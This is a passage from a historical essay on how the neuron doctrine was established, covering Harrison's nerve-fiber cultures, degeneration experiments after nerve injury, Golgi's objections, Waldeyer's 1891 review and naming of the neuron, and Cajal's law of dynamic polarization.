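Harrison announced the results in 1907 in *Observations on the living developing nerve fiber*. He cut pieces of the future spinal cord from frog embryos about 3 millimeters long, in which no nerve fiber had yet formed. He put each piece in a drop of fresh lymph on a thin glass slip. When the lymph had clotted, he turned the slip over a hollow in a glass slide and sealed the edge with paraffin. Most preparations lived for about a week, and some for nearly four weeks. He could watch the same piece from day to day under high magnification.

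Fibers grew out of the tissue into the clot. They were between 1.5 and 3 micrometers thick, and each had a swollen end with fine filaments that changed shape too quickly for him to draw them accurately. He saw the same kind of swelling in sections of normal embryos. Cajal had correctly inferred that growth cones move, even though the ones he studied were motionless.

One fiber grew almost 20 micrometers in 25 minutes (about 48 micrometers an hour), and another grew more than 25 micrometers in 50 minutes (about 30 micrometers an hour). The longest fiber reached 0.2 millimeters. Harrison published a fuller account in 1910, based on more than 200 preparations. Adler (2023), in *Development of Nerve Fibers Is Observed*, reports that fibers in the 1910 account grew 16 to 56 micrometers an hour and that the longest, which Harrison followed through 53 hours of growth, measured 1.15 millimeters.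 That fiber grew about 22 micrometers an hour on average.

These distances explain why the method worked when the microscope had failed to settle the structural question. A movement of 20 micrometers is about a hundred times the smallest separation that a good light microscope can resolve. Harrison only needed to see a fiber lengthen where there were no other cells for it to fuse with, and he could do that without seeing whether two surfaces touched.

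He also checked that the result was specific to nervous tissue. Pieces of future muscle, yolk tissue and belly skin survived in the same conditions but did not produce such fibers. In another test, he replaced a section of an embryo's spinal cord with a cylinder of clotted blood or lymph. After a few days, bare nerve fibers from the brain had grown well into the clot. This made it less likely that fibers grow only under the unusual conditions of a glass slide.

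The cultures gave less complete evidence of where each fiber began. Most fibers had nearly finished growing when Harrison first saw them, and many started deep inside the tissue, where he could not see them. When he tried to preserve the cultures for slicing, the fibers broke. But he saw several arise from individual cells in pieces taken from the head region. In 1908 Harrison published a drawing of a living cell that had come loose from a piece of spinal cord and lay alone in the clot, putting out a process.

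### Golgi's objection

Golgi gave his Nobel lecture in December 1906, a few months before Harrison's cultures. He doubted that embryonic nerve cells were independent, partly because Wilhelm His had relied mainly on ordinary stains. The black reaction revealed surprisingly complex structures in a chick embryo by the fourth day, so Golgi thought His might have missed a good deal. This was a fair criticism of His's evidence, but Harrison answered it with cultures in which fibers advanced into a clot with free, moving tips. Those fibers were not connected to a target, even by structures a stain might miss.

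Golgi also disputed the usual interpretation of Perroncito's experiments. He said they proved that new fibers come from the center, but not that each fiber comes from its own cell, because the side branches of fibers are intricately connected within the brain and spinal cord. A cut nerve cannot settle this, because its stump is still connected to the rest of the animal's nervous system. The process that grew from a single loose cell is much better evidence, because the cell was not connected to a network. It shows that one cell is enough to start a fiber, at least in a frog embryo.

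Golgi had pointed out that separate cells may join later, as embryonic cells do when they fuse to form skeletal muscle fibers. Harrison's cultures could not rule this out in nerves, because the fibers he measured ended in lymph, where they had nothing to fuse with. Harrison had concluded only that a fiber connects to its target "secondarily", and a connection made late could still be a fusion.

The embryological evidence is very hard to reconcile with a net that exists from the start, as Hensen's theory required. But a net that forms when growing axons arrive would produce the same free tips in the embryo and the same fibers in the clot. Golgi could adopt this second kind of net without contradicting himself, since he had already called the evidence for the multicellular origin of nerve cells "hardly conclusive". But he then had to assume that axon branches fuse on arrival throughout the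 gray matter, and embryology gave him no example of this. An observer would have had to watch a growth cone reach another cell, and a light microscope again could not have shown whether the two fused.

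## Degeneration after injury and where it stops

Embryology did not rule out that axons fuse with other cells after reaching them. Injury experiments could test this because researchers could do them on grown animals, in which any fusion would already have happened.

Cutting a nerve fiber disconnects its far part from the cell body. If nerve cells are separate, the far part should die up to its tip, and the cell it touches there should survive. If nerve cells are fused into a net, the far part is still joined to living cells at its other end. Those cells might keep it alive, so that the damage stops short of the tip, or they might sicken too. Either way, we would not expect the damage to stop exactly at the boundary between two cells. This reasoning assumes that whatever keeps a fiber alive can pass freely through a fused junction.

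### Waller's frogs

Anatomists call the breakdown of the severed part Wallerian degeneration, after the physician Augustus Waller, who described it in *Experiments on the Section of the Glossopharyngeal and Hypoglossal Nerves* (1850). Earlier experimenters had tied or cut nerves but disagreed about the result. Burdach saw no change in a frog's sciatic nerve a week after tying it, while Nasse found the fibers broken into granules five months after cutting it. Waller examined frogs at short intervals over several weeks. He chose nerves of the tongue because their last branches are visible under the microscope in a tiny fragment of tissue.

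His frogs usually died if he cut both glossopharyngeal nerves, which mainly serve taste, so he cut one and used the other side of the tongue for comparison. The cut fibers showed no visible change for two or three days. On the third or fourth day their contents turned cloudy, and by the fifth or sixth they had curdled into separate lumps. By about the twentieth day only rows of dark granules remained, some of which he could still find more than five months after the cut. When he cut the hypoglossal nerve, which moves the tongue, it began to change on the fifth day. When he cut the glossopharyngeal nerve, the tongue's other nerves stayed healthy, apart from a few touch fibers that travel with it.

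The damage therefore followed the cut fibers and spared their neighbors. But the tongue was the wrong place to test for a net of nerve cells, because these fibers end in muscle and in the small projections on the tongue's surface, not on other nerve cells. Golgi placed his network in the gray matter, so he could have accepted everything Waller saw.

The 1850 paper does not say that the stump still attached to the brain stays intact for a long time, or that nerve cells nourish their fibers, although *Historical Bibliography*, a catalog of medical classics, also credits it with both points. Waller ended the paper by attributing the breakdown to a few days' inactivity, and suggested that prolonged paralysis might have a similar effect. The nutritional explanation later became standard. According to *Progress in Medicine* (1900), a column in the British journal *The Hospital*, the pathologist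 Frederick Mott stated Waller's rule that every part of a nerve separated from its cell of origin degenerates, while the rest remains normal. Inactivity still mattered to the argument, because it can harm a cell that has lost its partner even if the two were never joined.

### Damage that travels back to the cell

Mott thought the rule needed correcting, partly because the cell of origin does not always stay normal. The German psychiatrist Bernhard von Gudden had removed nerves from newborn animals and found that the cells those nerves came from wasted away. Young animals suit this experiment because their nerve cells react more severely to injury than those of adults.

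August Forel, who had worked under Gudden, used evidence of this kind in 1887. Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría report that he saw that motor cells in the brain atrophied after he cut the roots of their nerves. He concluded that nerve cells are independent units, as Wilhelm His had already done by studying embryos.

The atrophy is good evidence that a fiber and its cell belong together, but weaker evidence that the pair is separate from other nerve cells. Many other fibers end on a motor cell, and if they fused with it, their own cells might have kept it alive. That the cell wasted anyway counts somewhat against fusion. But a motor cell that has lost its muscle could waste from disuse as easily inside a net as outside one. Forel's case was only as strong as the contrast between the cells whose roots he had cut and their uninjured neighbors, which was hard to see while anatomists had to wait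 for cells to shrink or disappear.

### The Marchi and Nissl methods

Two newer methods made the contrast clearer in the 1890s. The older of the two, the Weigert stain, colors healthy myelin, so a dead tract shows up as a pale patch, which is easy to overlook if only a few fibers have died. The Marchi method uses osmium to blacken the fatty droplets that form when myelin breaks down, and it leaves healthy myelin pale. This makes a few dying fibers visible among thousands of healthy ones, and sooner after the injury. In 1899 the same column, *Progress in Medicine*, summarized a review by the anatomist Lewellys Barker, who found that the Marchi and Weigert results agreed in showing that degeneration after an injury did not extend beyond the neurons involved.

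The Nissl method stains clumps of material in the cell body, now called Nissl bodies. These clumps change almost immediately after someone cuts the cell's axon, so researchers no longer had to wait for atrophy. According to Mott, the cell reacts and then repairs itself if the axon regrows, but degenerates if the axon cannot regrow. Anatomists could therefore damage a tract and search for the cells that reacted. They used this method to trace one tract that runs down the spinal cord back to cells in Deiters' nucleus.

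A single cut now produced black droplets in the severed part of the axon and altered clumps in the cell body, which together outlined one cell. Anatomists successfully used the Nissl method to find where a tract began, which they could not have done if the reaction in the cell body had regularly spread to neighboring cells.

The Marchi method could not show exactly where degeneration stopped, because it depends on myelin, which ends before the axon reaches the next cell. It could show that the next cell's own myelinated axon was healthy, but not whether the first axon had died right up to its tip or whether the damage had spread a short way into the next cell's dendrites. Barker's claim about nutrition was suitably cautious. He wrote that the facts were "most easily explicable" if the nervous system consisted of units.

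### Cells that shrink later

*Progress in Medicine* acknowledged that degeneration may spread to a second set of cells after a very long time. But it said that the fibers of this second set shrink and become thinner, whereas cut fibers disintegrate completely and the body absorbs them.

Disuse can explain shrinkage without any fusion. Dickinson had shown that nerves atrophy long after an amputation even when the structures that directly regulate their nutrition are intact. Waller had noticed a similar change in muscle fibers, which are not continuous with nerve fibers. In the small projections of the tongue, the muscle fibers were usually paler and narrower on the cut side than on the healthy side.

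The distinction looked less secure by the 1930s. Gibson's (1935) master's thesis at McGill University, *A Morphological Study of Interneuronal Connections*, reviewed the later cases. In one, the physiologist Charles Sherrington had examined a monkey only thirteen days after its spinal cord was cut at chest level. Well below the cut, some motor cells had lost much of their Nissl material, and their nuclei had moved to one side. The axons of these cells were not degenerating, and Sherrington had ruled out inflammation of the cord.

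Opponents of the neuron doctrine cited such cases as evidence against it. In 1934 Niessl von Mayendorf described three people, aged 53, 80 and 90, with softening of the brain, and argued that a neuron is a chain of cells that the cerebral cortex keeps alive. These cases are poor evidence, weaker than Sherrington's monkey, because people with brain disease at those ages can lose nerve cells for many other reasons.

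Cajal replied in the same year that nerve cells suffer when they lose the cells they work with, and that after months or years they may atrophy and degenerate from disuse unless other connections keep them active. This is plausible, and it is partly testable because a cell that loses its only source of impulses should fare worse than one that loses a few of many. But once Cajal allowed for degeneration as well as shrinkage, he could no longer use the difference between them to tell separate cells from fused ones. His doctrine also predicted less than one in which the damage stops at the injured cell, because the second cell could now stay healthy, shrink or degenerate.

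The Nissl reaction was difficult to interpret. Minea reported in 1934 that a cell shows no important reaction to the cutting of its axon if the experimenter puts a local anesthetic on the cut end. If he was right, a signal from the wound, rather than the loss of part of the cell, may trigger the reaction. A signal could pass between separate cells, so a Nissl reaction in a second cell would not show that the two had fused. Gibson sensibly concluded that researchers would have to understand the reaction better before basing arguments on it.

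### Golgi's objection and nutrition within a net

In his 1906 Nobel lecture, Golgi called the proof that others had found in Waller's law "completely worthless". He argued that degeneration away from an injury could reflect a general effect on larger or smaller areas of the nervous system, and that the law was therefore no evidence against close connections between cells through his network.

A general effect on a territory should harm everything in it, and Golgi did not explain how it could harm only the cut fibers. In Waller's frogs, healthy nerves ran through the same half of the tongue as dying ones.

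Golgi had better evidence that nutrition can be local. He thought dendrites helped to feed the cell, and he cited experiments in which Monti blocked small blood vessels in the brain. The cells began to waste at the tips of their dendrites, and only in those that pointed toward the blocked vessel. In a patient with chorea, which causes involuntary movements, Golgi had also found calcium deposits to be much more common in the outermost dendrites of the Purkinje cells than in the cell bodies or axons. If part of a cell can be damaged before the rest, the edge of the damage need not be the edge of the cell, and a net with many local supplies of nutrition might confine damage too.

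Blood supply cannot explain why a cut fiber breaks down, though. Waller suspected that he had injured blood vessels in some of his experiments, but the cut fibers broke down while other nerves in the same tissue survived. A fiber evidently needs something from its cell body as well. A supporter of the net could say that each cell body feeds the part of the net nearest to it. The tip of a cut axon should then be among the last parts to die, because it would be fused to a living cell that could feed it, even though its own cell body may be many centimeters away.

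A net would avoid this prediction if nourishment traveled only outward, from the cell body to the tip of the axon. The cell at the far end could not feed the tip, even through an open junction. The cut axon would die exactly as far as the junction, and the next cell would live because it has its own nucleus. Degeneration experiments alone cannot rule out such a net. But anyone who proposed it would have conceded the nutritional claim of the neuron doctrine, since each cell would maintain only its own axon.

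### Dying endings on healthy cells

To test the more ordinary kind of net, anatomists had to see the tips of axons. They could look for the small swellings there, called *boutons terminaux*. In adult cats, the swellings on the motor cells of the spinal cord measured from about 1.1 by 0.5 micrometers to 2.2 by 1.1, large enough to see with a light microscope. Cajal's silver stain of 1903 colored both the swellings and the fibers leading to them.

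In 1893, Nikolajew cut frogs' vagus nerves, which run to the heart, and found that the endings on the heart's nerve cells degenerated while the cells beneath them remained normal. Lawrentjew confirmed this in 1929.

In 1932 Ebbe Hoff, of Sherrington's laboratory at Oxford, published a study of the same process in the spinal cord. He cut the posterior roots, which carry sensory fibers into the cord, and also cut the cord itself lengthwise and across. Cutting a root is the cleaner experiment because it injures the incoming fibers without touching the cells they end on. Hoff never saw degenerating neurofibrils inside the receiving cells. He found similar changes in monkeys, and Foerster, Gagel and Sheehan confirmed his work on monkeys in 1933.

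Gibson repeated the experiment with five female cats of about two kilograms each. He cut the spinal cord completely at two levels, in the chest region and at the first lumbar vertebra. He later stained small blocks of the cord with silver and sliced them thinly. The two men described much the same sequence.

| Time after the cut | Hoff's account of the swellings | Gibson's account of the swellings |
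|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Slightly enlarged, dark and granular | Evenly enlarged, from about 2 to 2.4 micrometers across |
| 48 hours | Larger and almost opaque | Irregular, with the hollow center gone |
| 72 hours | Granular, spatula-shaped masses | Longer and spatula-shaped, but still uniform inside |
| 96 hours | Completely degenerated | Granular and about to break up |
| 120 hours and later | Gone by the end of the sixth day | In fragments, then scattered granules |

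Hoff also checked that he was not looking at ordinary decay after death by removing a piece of healthy spinal cord and keeping it at body temperature in sterile salt solution for 24 hours. The swellings in it broke down into granules but did not enlarge first, so he could tell this decay from degeneration after injury.

Hoff estimated that each large motor cell in the cord carries 300 to 350 of these swellings. Gibson saw 20 to 30 at one level of a single cell, which he thought agreed well with that figure. He also found normal and degenerating swellings on the same cell, presumably because they belonged to axons from different places, only some of which he had cut. An effect on the whole area would not readily produce this mixture. Gibson also reported that no cell with degenerating swellings on it was altered in any respect. If the cells formed a net in which each one nourished whatever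 was fused to it, these apparently healthy cells should have kept the swellings alive.

Enrico Sereni and John Young saw a similar mixture in cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses. In 1932 they cut a nerve leading to the stellate ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells. The swellings began to change within thirteen hours, but some of those on the dendrites survived, which indicated that the ganglion also received fibers from elsewhere. Degeneration was faster in warmer water, much as Waller had found it faster in summer.

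Gibson overstated the case when he concluded that the evidence from structure and disease was "unequivocally" in favor of the neuron doctrine. He admitted that the silver usually colored only a small proportion of the degenerating swellings, and that an ending might be damaged even if he saw no change in it. His stain was also a poor test of whether the receiving cells were healthy, because it was meant to show neurofibrils, while the changes in Sherrington's monkey were mainly in the Nissl bodies and the nucleus. Most of these observations came from the first week after the cut, so they provide little evidence about what happened to the receiving cells later.

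In diseased tissue, the receiving cell sometimes died first. Cajal noted that in some patients with general paralysis, a late form of syphilis, Purkinje cells had disappeared while the baskets around them survived. Achúcarro had found degenerating cells with normal endings on them in rabies. Experiments had also made the endings around Purkinje cells degenerate without harming the cells themselves. Either cell could therefore die while the other survived, at least for a time.

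In 1931 Clemente Estable examined tissue affected by Friedreich's disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system, and found swellings that had detached from their cells. If a thread had joined a swelling to its cell, torn ends might have remained on the swelling or on the cell's surface, but he found none. However, a broken thread too thin for his microscope would have left no visible trace.

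## Waldeyer's 1891 synthesis

By 1891 anatomists had Cajal's slides, His's studies of embryos and Forel's work on injured nerves, but not yet Harrison's cultures or the experiments on dying nerve endings. That year Wilhelm Waldeyer, professor of anatomy in Berlin, reviewed the evidence and named the separate nerve cell the neuron.

Waldeyer's review appeared in the *Deutsche medizinische Wochenschrift*, a German medical weekly. Bock dates the installments between 29 October and 10 December 1891, and the page ranges that Garrison and colleagues list total nineteen pages. Waldeyer gathered results from His, Forel, Cajal, Kölliker, Nansen, the Swedish anatomist Gustaf Retzius and others, and reported no experiments of his own.

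### Fibers and cells as one unit

Textbooks of the time treated nerve cells and nerve fibers as separate components. *Recent Discoveries in the Nervous System* quotes the 1891 edition of *Quain's Anatomy*, which names fibers and cells as the two "structural elements" of nervous tissue. An 1887 edition of *Gray's Anatomy* makes a similar division. Anatomists had known since Deiters that some fibers start from cells, but a reader of these books could still suppose, as Gerlach had, that other fibers start from a net.

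Waldeyer rejected that possibility. In a translation reproduced in Today in Science History's *Wilhelm von Waldeyer Quotes*, he wrote that the axons of all nerve fibers, motor and sensory, "have been proved to proceed directly from the cells". He added that they neither arise from a fiber network nor connect with one.

The evidence was better for where fibers begin than for where they end. Golgi himself had traced motor fibers back to single cells. But "proved" was too strong even for the origins of fibers. Anton Dohrn published a large set of drawings that same year to support his view that chains of cells build the peripheral nerves, and nobody had yet done the experiments on frog embryos that gave evidence against his view. Waldeyer's denial of any connection with a network had even weaker support, since it depended on where stained branches seemed to stop. Golgi still believed that sensory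 fibers broke up in his network and reached nerve cells only through it.

### A supporter's doubts

The German neurologist Ludwig Edinger agreed with Waldeyer but was much less confident. In *Bericht über die Leistungen auf dem Gebiet der Anatomie des Centralnervensystems*, a survey of research from 1891, he counted 162 publications on the anatomy of the central nervous system. Several were general accounts of the new view, and he thought Waldeyer's was the fullest and clearest.

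Edinger's own research kept leading him to the view held by Waldeyer, Kölliker, Cajal, His and Forel. Yet he found it extremely hard to tell which side was right. He admitted that in a successful Golgi preparation, he had trouble seeing anything except the meshwork Golgi described. The case for separate cells came mainly from slides in which one cell or fiber had turned black and others had not stained at all. He wrote that such slides seemed very instructive, but he was uneasy about relying on a partial stain.

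He therefore welcomed new work by Retzius, who had injected methylene blue into living crustaceans, worms, lancelets and hagfish. Retzius found that the processes of their nerve cells branched freely and lay against one another without sticking together. Edinger considered this complete proof that these animals have no nerve net.

Retzius's results were a useful check on the silver stain. They also showed how the parts of an entire ganglion fit together, which Edinger thought might be their greatest value. But they came from a light microscope, so Edinger was wrong to call them complete proof. And they did not directly test Golgi's claims, which concerned the gray matter of vertebrates, whose brains are far more crowded.

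### The definition

Golgi quoted Waldeyer's definition in his Nobel lecture because he thought people had begun to use "neuron" in a different sense. Waldeyer wrote that the nervous system consists of innumerable nerve units, or neurons, which are "anatomically and genetically independent of each other". Each unit consists of a cell body, a fiber and terminal branches. "Genetically" here refers to origin in the embryo.

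Waldeyer's definition covers two of the four claims in the neuron doctrine, structure and development. The claim about structure rested mainly on the Golgi stain, with methylene blue as a check. The claim about development rested mainly on His's work, as Golgi pointed out. Waldeyer included Forel among his sources, but the definition leaves out the claim about nutrition, which injury experiments test most directly.

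It is less clear whether Waldeyer also treated the neuron as a unit of function. Golgi noted that Waldeyer's definition does not do so, but that Waldeyer came closer at the end of the review. There he wrote that the main result of the new research was a sharper division of the nervous system into its anatomical and functional parts. He had little physiological evidence for this. Ten years later, the German writer Werner Rosenthal reviewed two surveys of the debate, by the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the physiologist Max Verworn. Rosenthal wrote in *Der gegenwärtige Stand der Neuronlehre* that physiologists had hardly taken part in working out the functional side of the doctrine.

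Waldeyer also accepted that impulses could travel through a neuron in either direction, from the cell body to the terminal branches or back. The exception was motor impulses, which he said could only travel outward from the cell body. This was reasonable in 1891, because physiologists knew from electrical measurements that the long axons of peripheral nerves can conduct both ways, and anatomists could not see from a stained slide which way an impulse had gone. In June of that year, Cajal had already told a congress in Valencia that dendrites receive impulses and axons pass them on, but this became part of the doctrine as a general law only later. Golgi still did not regard it as essential in 1906.

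The definition does not mention dendrites, which Waldeyer may have counted as part of the cell body. Either way, an anatomist could accept his wording and still believe, as Golgi did, that dendrites mainly feed the cell.

### How the name helped

"Neuron," an old Greek word for a sinew, already had other anatomical uses. Benjamin Lowne had used it in 1883 for the neural part of an insect's compound eye, and Burt Wilder in 1884 for the brain and spinal cord together. Today in Science History traces Waldeyer's first use of it to another medical weekly, the *Berliner klinische Wochenschrift*, on 13 July 1891, more than three months before the review began to appear. There he listed four parts instead of three, counting the side branches of the axon separately. *Etymology and the neuron(e)* credits the English anatomist Alexander Hill with first using the word in English for a nerve cell and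 its processes, and adds that people took some time to agree on its meaning.

The word "neuron" was useful because "nerve cell" could mean just the cell body, and "nerve fiber" suggested something separate. Anatomists could now refer to the cell body and its axon, which might be a meter long, as one object. Doctors could also describe pathways more simply, for example by treating the route from the cerebral cortex to a muscle as a chain of two or more neurons, and could ask which one a disease had damaged.

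The review also saved readers a great deal of work. Few doctors would have read 162 publications, and some of the most important papers were in Spanish or in the yearbook of a Norwegian museum. Waldeyer summarized the main results in a German weekly, with the authority of a Berlin professor.

But the name is easy to overrate. His, Kölliker, Arthur van Gehuchten and Michael von Lenhossék all wrote overviews at about the same time, and Edinger remarked that his earlier reports had already told his readers most of what these contained. Rosenthal, following Hoche and Verworn, thought the doctrine was accepted quickly because several people had stated its main conclusion before Waldeyer named it. Verworn emphasized that research on stained tissue, embryos and injured nerves all supported the same conclusion. That agreement more plausibly explains why anatomists who knew the evidence were convinced.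 The name probably mattered more to doctors and students, who needed a short version of what specialists had already concluded.

### Support for one claim counted as support for all

People who said they accepted the neuron doctrine did not all mean the same thing by it. Hoche and Verworn surveyed the same debate within about a year of each other and disagreed about what the doctrine essentially claimed. Golgi described it differently again in 1906. Cajal gave the longest list of its claims, in a work published in 1935. Scheuerlein, Pape-Köhler and Köckerling (2021) summarize that list as six principles in *Wilhelm Waldeyer*.

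| Version | What the doctrine claims |
|---|---|
| Waldeyer, 1891 | Nerve units are independent in their anatomy and their origin |
| Hoche, 1899 | A neuron is one cell in development and structure, stays separate because its processes end freely, and works as a unit |
| Verworn, 1900 | A nerve cell and its nerve fiber are a single cell |
| Golgi's summary, 1906 | A neuron comes from one embryonic cell, remains one cell in the adult, and is a unit of function; others had added that neurons only touch and that each is a unit of nutrition |
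| Cajal, 1935 | A neuron is a unit of anatomy, development, function, nutrition, disease and electrical activity |

Verworn said that nobody had yet established undisputed facts about whether neurons are connected. If he had to choose, he thought it most probable that many neurons in adult animals are joined by continuous living substance or by fibrils. This contradicted the neuron doctrine as Hoche defined it, but not as Verworn did, because on Verworn's definition a cell and its fiber can be one cell even if the fiber's tip later fuses with another.

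Golgi could have agreed with a good deal of Verworn's version. He said that everyone already knew the nerve cell and its fiber were continuous, and he objected to writers who used "neuron" when they meant only "nerve cell". This objection was fair, because a doctor who wrote that a disease attacked the motor neurons might mean only that certain cells and their fibers died together. Someone counting supporters of the doctrine could take this as agreement that the cells were separate from their neighbors. Golgi also complained that doctors who wanted to seem up to date treated the doctrine as an article of faith.

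Anatomists could misjudge evidence in the same way. Gudden's experiments on newborn animals supported the neuron doctrine in Verworn's sense, but did much less to show that cells stay separate, as Hoche's version requires. An anatomist who asked only whether the experiments supported "the neuron doctrine" would answer yes and might miss this difference.

Suppose an anatomist thinks each of the four claims has a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, so he should be much less sure of the whole doctrine than of any one claim.

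The best defense of grouping the claims is that they are not really independent. If nerve cells are like most other cells in the body, we should expect them to develop separately, keep their own boundaries and maintain their own processes. Finding that they develop separately makes it somewhat more likely that they stay separate, because a net would need a later stage of fusion. This can raise the doctrine's probability above 66 percent, but not above that of its least probable claim. In 1891, anatomists had much better evidence that an axon grows from one cell than that axon branches throughout the adult gray matter end without fusing.

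Once most anatomists accepted the doctrine, they paid less attention to evidence against it. Cajal later cited Dogiel's methylene blue slides in his own support, but Dogiel had used the same dye on the retina and by 1893 had concluded that its cells were connected. Rosenthal reports that anatomists took little notice of Dogiel's objection to the neuron doctrine or of the early work of István Apáthy, who described continuous neurofibrils in worms. They had some reason to be skeptical of a few results that conflicted with so many others, but evidence about embryos or injured nerves was a poor reason to ignore Dogiel's finding, which concerned structure.

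### Waldeyer's share of the credit

Cajal dismissed Waldeyer's contribution, writing that Waldeyer had not investigated the connections between nerve cells himself and had merely produced "a popular review of my works in a German weekly" and invented a word. This is partly fair, but the review also covered other researchers' work, and the developmental half of the definition owed more to Wilhelm His.

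Historians disagree about how much Waldeyer contributed. *Wilhelm von Waldeyer-Hartz* calls him the founder of the neuron theory and includes all four claims in it, even the one about nutrition, which his definition lacks. Scheuerlein and colleagues call him one of its founders, but say his merit lay more in summarizing and naming new ideas than in original research. They also say Cajal established the idea after Waldeyer proposed it, but Cajal had already argued for independent nerve cells in 1888. Saceleanu, Mohan and colleagues (2022), in *Wilhelm von Waldeyer*, also think his main contribution was the name. A catalog description of Shepherd's *Foundations of the neuron doctrine* (1991) calls Cajal the doctrine's main architect, while Bock gives more credit than most to His, Forel and Nansen. The more modest assessments of Waldeyer fit the record better, because others had made the observations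 and drawn the main conclusion before he wrote.

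## The law of dynamic polarization

In 1891, Waldeyer accepted that most impulses might travel through a neuron in either direction. That same year, Cajal and the Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten proposed that impulses always enter a neuron by the dendrites and cell body and leave by the axon. Cajal called this the law of dynamic polarization. It divides a neuron into a part that receives impulses (the dendrites and cell body), a part that conducts them (the axon) and a part that distributes them (the axon's final branches).

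Most anatomists then believed that dendrites mainly nourished the cell. According to De Felipe's *Cajal and Neural Circuits*, Cajal broke with this view in 1889, when he suggested that at least some dendrites receive impulses. Baratas Díaz (1994), in *Significacion historica de La rétine des vertébrés de Santiago Ramon y Cajal*, finds an early version of the law in Cajal's 1889 paper on the bird retina.

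### Reading the direction from the organ

Stained slices do not show which way an impulse travelled, so Cajal began with organs whose function shows where an impulse starts and where it must end.

The clearest case is smell. The lining of the nose contains cells with two processes. One reaches the surface, and the other, a very thin axon, runs to the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain, where it ends in a small round tangle called a glomerulus. Larger cells in the bulb, including the mitral cells, send a thick dendrite into the glomerulus and an axon to the cerebral cortex. In *La fine structure des centres nerveux*, his 1894 Croonian Lecture to the Royal Society in London, Ramón y Cajal reported that no branch of an olfactory fiber leaves the glomerulus, and that the only fibers entering it from the bulb are these dendrites. If so, a smell signal can reach the rest of the brain only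 by passing from the axon to the dendrite.

This is a strong argument that dendrites conduct impulses, because the impulse has no other route. In his Nobel lecture, Golgi asked how dendrites could serve only to receive impulses when some spread out at the brain's surface and even enter the membranes covering it. Cajal had a good answer for the dendrites at the surface. He and a colleague, Calleja, had found that the axons from the olfactory bulb end only in the outermost layer of the cortex, where the dendrites of its pyramidal cells spread out. He had no such explanation for the dendrites in the membranes.

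The retina has three rows of cells. Light excites the first row, the rods and cones. Each of these has a fiber that runs inward to a layer of tangled processes, where the rod fibers end in small spheres and the cone fibers in wider feet with fine filaments. There they touch the outer tufts of the second row, the bipolar cells. Cajal found flat tufts on the bipolar cells that serve cones and upright tufts on those that serve rods. An inner process runs from each bipolar cell to a second tangled layer and ends against the dendrites of the third row, the ganglion cells. The axons of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. In birds, Cajal followed them to the optic lobe of the brain, where they branch against the outer dendrites of spindle-shaped cells, whose axons run deeper.

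The ganglion cell is good evidence for the law. An anatomist can tell its several branching dendrites from its one long axon without knowing which way the impulse travels, and the impulse must enter by the dendrites because the axon leads out of the eye. The bipolar cell is much weaker evidence, because it has two processes and neither is obviously the axon. Cajal admitted in 1893 that the theory applied to the retina only if he regarded the inner process as a true axon and the outer tuft as dendrites. He thought their shapes made this natural. But he also wrote that the retina confirmed the law, and the bipolar cell can't confirm it if he had to label the cell's parts to fit the law.

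He also left out the retina's horizontal and amacrine cells, because their role was "still very obscure". He knew that some fibers run the other way, from the brain to the retina, where they end around amacrine cells. We can therefore infer the direction of the eye's main route from its function, but not the direction of every connection in it.

In both the nose and the eye, dendrites lie on the side nearer the outside world, so these cases can't show whether an impulse's direction depends on the type of process or whether impulses simply run inward. The pathway for voluntary movement helps distinguish these explanations because it runs outward. Axons from pyramidal cells in the cortex descend to the spinal cord and end around the dendrites and bodies of motor cells, whose axons run to the muscles. The command still passes from axon to dendrite and leaves by an axon. Cajal's claim that the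 command starts in the dendrites of the pyramidal cells was less certain, because nobody knew where a voluntary act begins.

He then extended the rule by analogy to gray matter where no evidence outside the slide showed the direction of the currents. He was still careful about this in the Croonian Lecture, where he captioned the arrows in his spinal cord diagram as showing the "probable" direction.

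### William James's forward direction

The American psychologist William James had already proposed a one-way rule in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He suggested that the paths an animal is born with "all run one way", from sensory cells to motor cells and from motor cells to muscles, and he called this the "forward" direction. He described the rule as a hypothesis but thought it was beyond doubt, because every impression on the eye, ear or skin causes some movement, even if only an adjustment of the sense organ.

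Berlucchi (1999), in *Some aspects of the history of the law of dynamic polarization*, credits James as the first to suggest that impulses travel through the nervous system in only one direction. The credit is fair, but James's rule is about chains of cells. It does not specify which part of a cell receives and which part sends, so it could be true even if impulses could travel either way within each cell. Cajal's law makes the stronger claim that each cell also conducts in only one direction. Sherrington later found by experiment that a single neuron can conduct both ways but a chain of neurons cannot, so only James's rule was right.

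James reasoned from behavior, so his argument is independent of Cajal's slides. It also does not require separate cells, because an animal whose sensory and motor cells were fused could still turn sensations into movements. The argument therefore does not support the neuron doctrine.

### Cells that did not fit

The sensory cells of the spinal ganglia, small clusters beside the spinal cord, were the hardest to reconcile with the law. In adult mammals, each cell has a single process that soon divides in a T, with one branch running to the skin and the other into the spinal cord. The outer branch is long and has a myelin sheath, like an axon, but it carries impulses toward the cell.

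Cajal replied in 1891 that the outer branch was really a dendrite. In embryos, and in adult worms and mollusks, the corresponding cell has two separate processes, and he thought the outer one looked like a dendrite. He regarded the sheath as a later addition that the branch needed only because it was so long. Golgi rejected this. Cajal had some evidence from other animals and earlier stages of development, so he was not simply calling the branch a dendrite because it conducts inward, which would have made the law true by definition. But he had stopped using the adult shape of a process to identify it as soon as that shape conflicted with the law.

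Even if the outer branch is a dendrite, the stem of the T remains a problem. If an impulse has to go through the cell body, it must travel up the stem and back down, so the stem conducts in both directions.

Certain crook-shaped cells in the optic lobe raised a similar difficulty. Their axon grows out of a dendrite, well away from the cell body. Impulses that reach the cell body must travel outward along part of that dendrite to get to the axon, but under the law, dendrites should conduct toward the cell body. Cajal knew of these cells in 1891 but could not explain them.

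In 1897 he accepted that the original law was wrong and replaced it with one in which the dendrites and cell body conduct toward the axon, and the axon conducts away from them. An impulse no longer has to pass through the cell body. In the crook-shaped cell, it can run along the dendrite straight to the axon, and in the ganglion cell, it can cross from the outer branch to the inner one at the T.

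Golgi objected that he could see no direct path across the T. In his preparations, the neurofibrils of both branches turned at the junction and ran toward the cell body. This objection would be serious if impulses followed the neurofibrils, as many anatomists then supposed. But an impulse is an electrical change that spreads along the cell's outer membrane, so the course of the neurofibrils does not show the impulse's path.

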